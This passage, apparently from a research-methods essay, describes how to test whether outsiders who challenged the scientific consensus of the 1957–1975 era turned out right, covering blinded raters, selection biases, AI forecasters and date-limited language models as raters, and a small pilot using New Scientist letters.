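Researchers could score old disputes now, instead of waiting decades for the answers to new questions. But anyone who works on these disputes can find out who won, and that knowledge could affect which disputes they choose, how they describe each side and how convincing they find the arguments.

### Drawing the disputes

Researchers choose a period, such as 1957 to 1975, that ended long enough ago for most of its disputes to be over, and draw disputes only from documents of that period. Textbooks and review articles show what specialists accepted, and letters columns show who objected, including people with no training in the field. Researchers can pick journal issues at random, read the letters in order, and take the first one that rejects a claim that a textbook or review of the time presented as settled. They should list the letters they passed over so that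 others can check that they did not skip dull disputes.

In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) similarly sampled old measles epidemics to test AI forecasts. They used every American season from 1928 to 1962, the last before the vaccine, and every state with enough data, which gave 1,339 series of case counts. For house prices and hyperinflation, however, they chose episodes in which they already knew that rapid growth had ended. A researcher who takes disputes from a history of scientific revolutions also selects cases by their outcome, and will find many outsiders who won.

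Coders should record each position from documents of the time, because later accounts tend to keep the parts that turned out to be right. A modern textbook credits Wegener with the idea that continents move. A coder who read Wegener's own work would also score, as a separate claim, his estimate of how fast Greenland was moving, which was far too high.

Original documents can mislead too. Vickers and colleagues mention Arthur Mirsky, an American geologist who publicly overstated his opposition to continental drift because, he explained, he "got the urge to sound more hardline". Coders should therefore look at several specialists before deciding how firmly a field held its view.

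Few fields surveyed their members decades ago, so researchers usually have to infer the past consensus. Vickers suggests checking whether specialists still debate a question at their conferences, and researchers can do this for past disputes by reading old conference proceedings. The proceedings should come from several countries. American journals alone would make the consensus against Wegener look more complete than it was, since geologists in South Africa, for example, were more open to continental drift.

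### Hiding the outcome from the raters

Researchers need only a list of disputes and their outcomes to work out how often outsiders won. They also need raters to test whether a careful reader at the time could have picked the winners, the ability Lewis thought outsiders lacked.

For each dispute, one person copies about a page of each side's argument in the original words, because someone who knows the outcome may write a summary that favours the winner. They remove the names, label the sides A and B at random, and cut any sign of which side the experts took. These steps are needed because Fischhoff's hindsight experiments showed that asking people to ignore an outcome they already know is not enough. Raters then score how strong each side's evidence is and how clear its claim is, and estimate the probability that A is right. Clarity matters because a vague claim can seem to match almost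 any later discovery.

Suppose outsiders were right in 10 of 100 disputes, and 7 of those 10 were among the 25 in which raters found the outsider's case strongest. Outsiders would then have been right in 28 percent of the disputes where their case looked strong and 4 percent of the rest. Readers could have identified the disputes where outsiders were more likely to be right, but they would have done better to believe the experts even in those.

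Raters will recognise famous disputes even after researchers carefully remove the names, since few educated people could read about matching coastlines without thinking of Wegener. Raters should therefore say whether they recognised each case and who they think won. If a rater recognised a case, the researchers should discard that rating and find another rater, but keep the dispute in the count. Suppose outsiders won 10 of 100 disputes, and raters recognise 6 of those 10 and 4 of the other 90. Dropping the ten recognised disputes would leave 4 wins in 90, cutting the outsiders' success rate from 10 percent to 4.4 percent.

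Raters with no knowledge of a field recognise fewer cases but are also worse at judging its evidence. Specialists in a neighbouring subject may be the best compromise.

### Missing losers and modern judges

Outsiders who lost left fewer records, because editors rejected many of their letters and most of their manuscripts have not survived. Suppose outsiders sent a journal 1,000 challenges, 50 of them correct, and the editor printed 30 of the correct ones and 95 of the wrong ones. A researcher who read the journal would find that outsiders were right 24 percent of the time, when the true rate was 5 percent. If editors were at all good at spotting hopeless letters, the success rate in a letters column is an upper limit on outsiders' true success rate. Archives that kept everything, such as the Göttingen academy's correspondence on Fermat's Last Theorem, would give a better estimate.

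Judging the outcomes introduces the opposite bias. Researchers will usually look up what specialists believe today, so they count any expert error that nobody has found as a win for the experts. They can limit this bias by separating disputes that a direct test settled, such as a trial or a satellite measurement, from those where the only evidence is current opinion. If outsiders do much worse in the second group, some of their apparent defeats may be expert errors that nobody has found.

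Some disputes are still unresolved. In 2001 the economists Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson published a paper on how colonial institutions shaped countries' later wealth, and in 2012 David Albouy challenged its data. *Seeking Scientific Consensus* reports a survey of 352 experts, mainly scholars who had cited one of these or similar papers. They reached no consensus on whether the original results held up, although slightly more sided with Albouy. This dispute was between economists, not with an outsider, but disputes with outsiders can stay open just as long. If researchers drop open cases, their sample will overrepresent questions that were easy to settle. They should report how the result would change if every open case were decided in the outsider's favor, and if none were.

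### AI forecasters as raters

AI systems could rate thousands of disputes cheaply. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, asked one forecasting system how likely it was that American respiratory infections would halve by 2040. The system answered 7 percent in five minutes, citing 212 sources, for 8 dollars. Another company's system gave 8.8 percent, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10 percent. Their agreement does not show they are right, since all three probably used much the same evidence.

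Contests with known outcomes give better evidence. Metaculus compares teams of AI systems with ten professional forecasters. Its *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that the AI team was 20 points per question behind in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 points behind in spring 2026, when the professionals answered 99 of the 297 questions. The 2026 gap was too small to distinguish from chance (*p* = 0.247), but the two groups may still differ, because the 95 percent range for the gap ran from the AI team being 4.9 points behind to 2.4 points ahead.

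Other comparisons point the same way. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reported that AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first, in a Metaculus tournament that August. De Neufville, a forecaster, had written a year earlier that AI could not compete with the best humans on social and political questions, though he has since worked with a company that builds such systems.

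Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim of parity. The company, which sells forecasts by human superforecasters, argues that many ForecastBench questions can be answered from sports or climate records and are unlike the new situations its clients ask about. It also suspects that AI systems copy market prices. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) examined the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by 11 August. Of those with enough settled market questions, 442 scored worse than the market price they had been shown, and none had demonstrably beaten it, including the superforecasters' median. Copying is a particular danger in a test on past disputes because a rater who knows which side the experts took can score well by agreeing with them, so the pages shown to raters must hide the experts' side.

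More capable AI models can make worse forecasts. Merrill and colleagues gave about 30 models data from the first 12 weeks of each measles season and asked for a range of future case counts. The more capable models did better two weeks ahead but worse at 16 and 20 weeks. They set the top of their ranges too high, as if cases would keep growing, but most epidemics faded. The same happened with Covid-19 cases, house prices and hyperinflation. When forecasting Brazilian inflation, one model's output mentioned that a currency reform might stop the rise, but the model followed the trend anyway and gave a central estimate about seven million times too high.

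Yes-no questions hide this failure. Suppose two models both give a 90 percent chance that cases will pass 1,000, and the count is 800. Both get a Brier score of 0.81, even if one model's range went up to 5,000 and the other's to 5 million. For disputes about quantities, such as Levitt's over Covid deaths, researchers should therefore ask for ranges as well as yes-no answers. They should not assume that the newest model is the best rater for these disputes.

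### Models that stop at a date

The larger problem is that an ordinary AI system's training data includes how the old disputes ended. *TEMPO* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) reports that models routinely use later knowledge when tested on past events, and that instructions to ignore it fail when it bears on the answer. Removing the facts from the model would not work either, because a fact that is legitimate evidence in a dispute from 1970 may give away the answer to one from 1950. Zhang and Stadie instead train models to keep later facts out of their reasoning, with a penalty for each one that appears. A model could still lean towards the winning side because of facts it leaves out of its reasoning.

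A model trained only on text from before a date avoids the problem at its source. Researchers have built several families:

| Models | Training text ends | Use in a test of old disputes |
|---|---|---|
| **TypewriterLM** | 1913 | Nineteenth-century disputes |
| **Ranke-4B** | Several dates from 1913 to 1946 | Early debates about continental drift |
| **Talkie-1930** | 1930 | The same debates, with a larger model |
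| **StoriesLM** | Yearly, 1900 to 1963 | Limited, because these models fill in missing words and do not write answers |
| **ChronoGPT** | Yearly, 1999 to 2024 | Recent disputes, such as which psychology findings would replicate |

*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) adds models trained on Polish text from before 1918, which could help with disputes outside the English-speaking world. None of the families in the table has a model that writes answers and whose training text ends between 1946 and 1999, so they do not cover the period suggested above.

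To check for leaks, researchers ask a model about events after its cutoff. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) describes such a test on instruction-following versions of ChronoGPT. For years within their training period, the models got 67 of 83 items about American presidents right and 76 of 80 about major events. They got none right for later years.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, ran a broader test when they built TypewriterLM, asking several historical models about 1,744 events since 1700. In their lenient count, they included any answer that showed real knowledge of the event. In their strict count, they included only those that also gave the correct year.

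| Model | Events before the cutoff, strict | Before the cutoff, lenient | Events after the cutoff, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Talkie-1930** | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| **TypewriterLM** | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| **TimeCapsuleLLM**, ends in 1875 | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |

The figures are for the versions of Talkie-1930 and TypewriterLM that recalled the most under the strict count. TimeCapsuleLLM leaked nothing, but it also recalled almost nothing from its own period, so its clean result is little reassurance. Talkie-1930 could also name the president of the United States in 1936.

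Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to long-running serials that the library catalogue dated by their first year. This mistake is especially worrying here, because scientific journals are serials, and a misdated volume could reveal how a dispute ended. Leaks can also enter later, when developers use examples written by a modern AI to teach a model to answer questions. To prevent this, Luo and colleagues built the answers in their examples almost entirely from words in documents published before 1913.

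Before using such a model, researchers should ask it directly how each sampled dispute ended, since a test on presidents and wars may not reveal leaked knowledge of geology. They also need to check whether it can judge an argument. TypewriterLM answered 27.9 percent of a set of harder school science questions correctly, and guessing would score about 25 percent because most of the questions offer four choices. A smaller modern model scored 51.6 percent. Part of the gap comes from the modern wording of such tests, but a rater this weak would add mostly noise. Date-limited models may become useful as they improve. For now, human raters who do not recognise the case are a better choice.

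### A record for future tests

If someone asks experts now what they believe and keeps the answers, future researchers won't have to guess. In 2023 Vickers proposed an institute to do this, and it now exists at Durham University as the Centre for Scientific Community Opinion Polling and Evaluation, or C-SCOPE. It works in the same way as its pilot, the 2023 survey on the cause of Covid-19. More than 80 institutions have provisionally agreed to take part between 2024 and 2027. The staff test every survey on themselves and then on a group of 116 scientists before sending it out.

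The pilot showed that the measured consensus depends heavily on the method. Overall, 93.2 percent agreed that science had put the viral cause beyond reasonable doubt, below the 95 percent Vickers requires to call a claim safe. Physicists agreed as often as everyone else, so lack of expertise does not explain the shortfall. At Argentina's national research council, only 78 percent agreed. When Vickers and colleagues repeated the survey there with the simpler statement that the scientific evidence shows that a virus causes the disease, 142 of 143 agreed and one was neutral.

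Agreement also fell from 95.2 percent among the first 4,505 replies to 93.2 percent by the end, so slower responders may be more doubtful. Vickers and colleagues conclude that each new result should be compared with a baseline from the same method rather than a fixed threshold. That is sensible for comparing statements, but it leaves Vickers's own rule without a clear way to tell which claims pass.

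C-SCOPE has since concentrated on life beyond Earth. Durham University's *Do aliens exist?* reports that 86.6 percent of 521 astrobiologists agreed that at least basic extraterrestrial life probably exists somewhere in the universe, while fewer than 2 percent disagreed. Nobody could ever show this statement to be false, so it is a poor one to score. A later poll asked whether scientists had probably found life on a particular planet, K2-18b. *Does a distant alien world harbor promising signs of life?* reports that most astrobiologists said no. Better telescopes might settle that question, and researchers would then have a dated record of what the field believed. The record would be more useful if C-SCOPE also asked for probabilities and kept a list of the outsiders who had publicly disagreed.

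### A pilot

A reader with three helpers could try the historical test on a small scale. A good source is the letters column of *New Scientist*, a British magazine published since 1956 that has many readers without scientific training. One person picks issues from 1957 to 1975 at random until they have found 60 letters that reject a claim accepted in a textbook or review of the time. Two people who have not seen the letters before rate the arguments, and a fourth looks up the outcomes without seeing the ratings.

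They fill in one sheet for each dispute:

| Entry | What to write | Who fills it in |
|---|---|---|
| **Source** | Issue, page and date | Sampler |
| **Accepted claim** | The exact words, and the textbook or review they come from | Sampler |
| **Challenge** | The exact words, including any figures | Sampler |
| **Challenger** | Training and work, or "unknown" | Sampler |
| **Basis** | Mechanism, past frequencies, own observations or somebody's authority | Sampler |
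| **Strength and clarity** | 1 to 5 for each side | Each rater |
| **Probability** | The chance that side A is right | Each rater |
| **Recognition** | The dispute and its winner, if the rater knows them | Each rater |
| **Outcome** | Experts right, challenger right, neither, or unresolved | Judge |
| **Evidence for the outcome** | A direct test or current expert opinion | Judge |

Many letters will give only a name and a town, so the sampler may have to look the writer up in a directory of the period. The sampler counts letters from specialists in the field separately, because they show how often dissenting experts were right. Letters from writers whose training remains unknown also need their own count. Sampling continues until there are 60 letters from outsiders.

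The sampler should not ask an AI system to find suitable letters, because the system might favour disputes that later became famous. But the group can show a modern AI system the finished pages and ask it to name each dispute, to see how many cases someone with a very wide knowledge of history could recognise.

The result table might look like this, with invented numbers:

| How the dispute ended | Experts right | Outsider right | Neither right | Total |
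|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A direct test settled it** | 25 | 3 | 4 | 32 |
| **Only expert opinion settled it** | 13 | 1 | 2 | 16 |
| **Unresolved** | | | | 12 |
| **All disputes** | 38 | 4 | 6 | 60 |

In this example, outsiders won 4 of the 48 settled disputes, or 8 percent. If every unresolved dispute went their way, they would have won 16 of 60, or 27 percent, and if none did, 4 of 60, or 7 percent. Experts would therefore win most of the 60 disputes however the open ones were resolved. Sixty disputes are enough to distinguish a success rate of one in ten from one in two, but too few to distinguish 5 percent from 15 percent. With only four outsider wins, the group could not tell whether the raters were good at spotting them.

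The pilot would also show whether a larger study is worth running. If the two raters give very different scores for the same page, the instructions need revising. If the judge cannot settle half of the disputes, the group should choose an earlier period or a field with more direct tests, such as medicine. A second person should repeat the sampler's work on ten issues. If the two pick different letters, the rule for choosing disputes is too loose.
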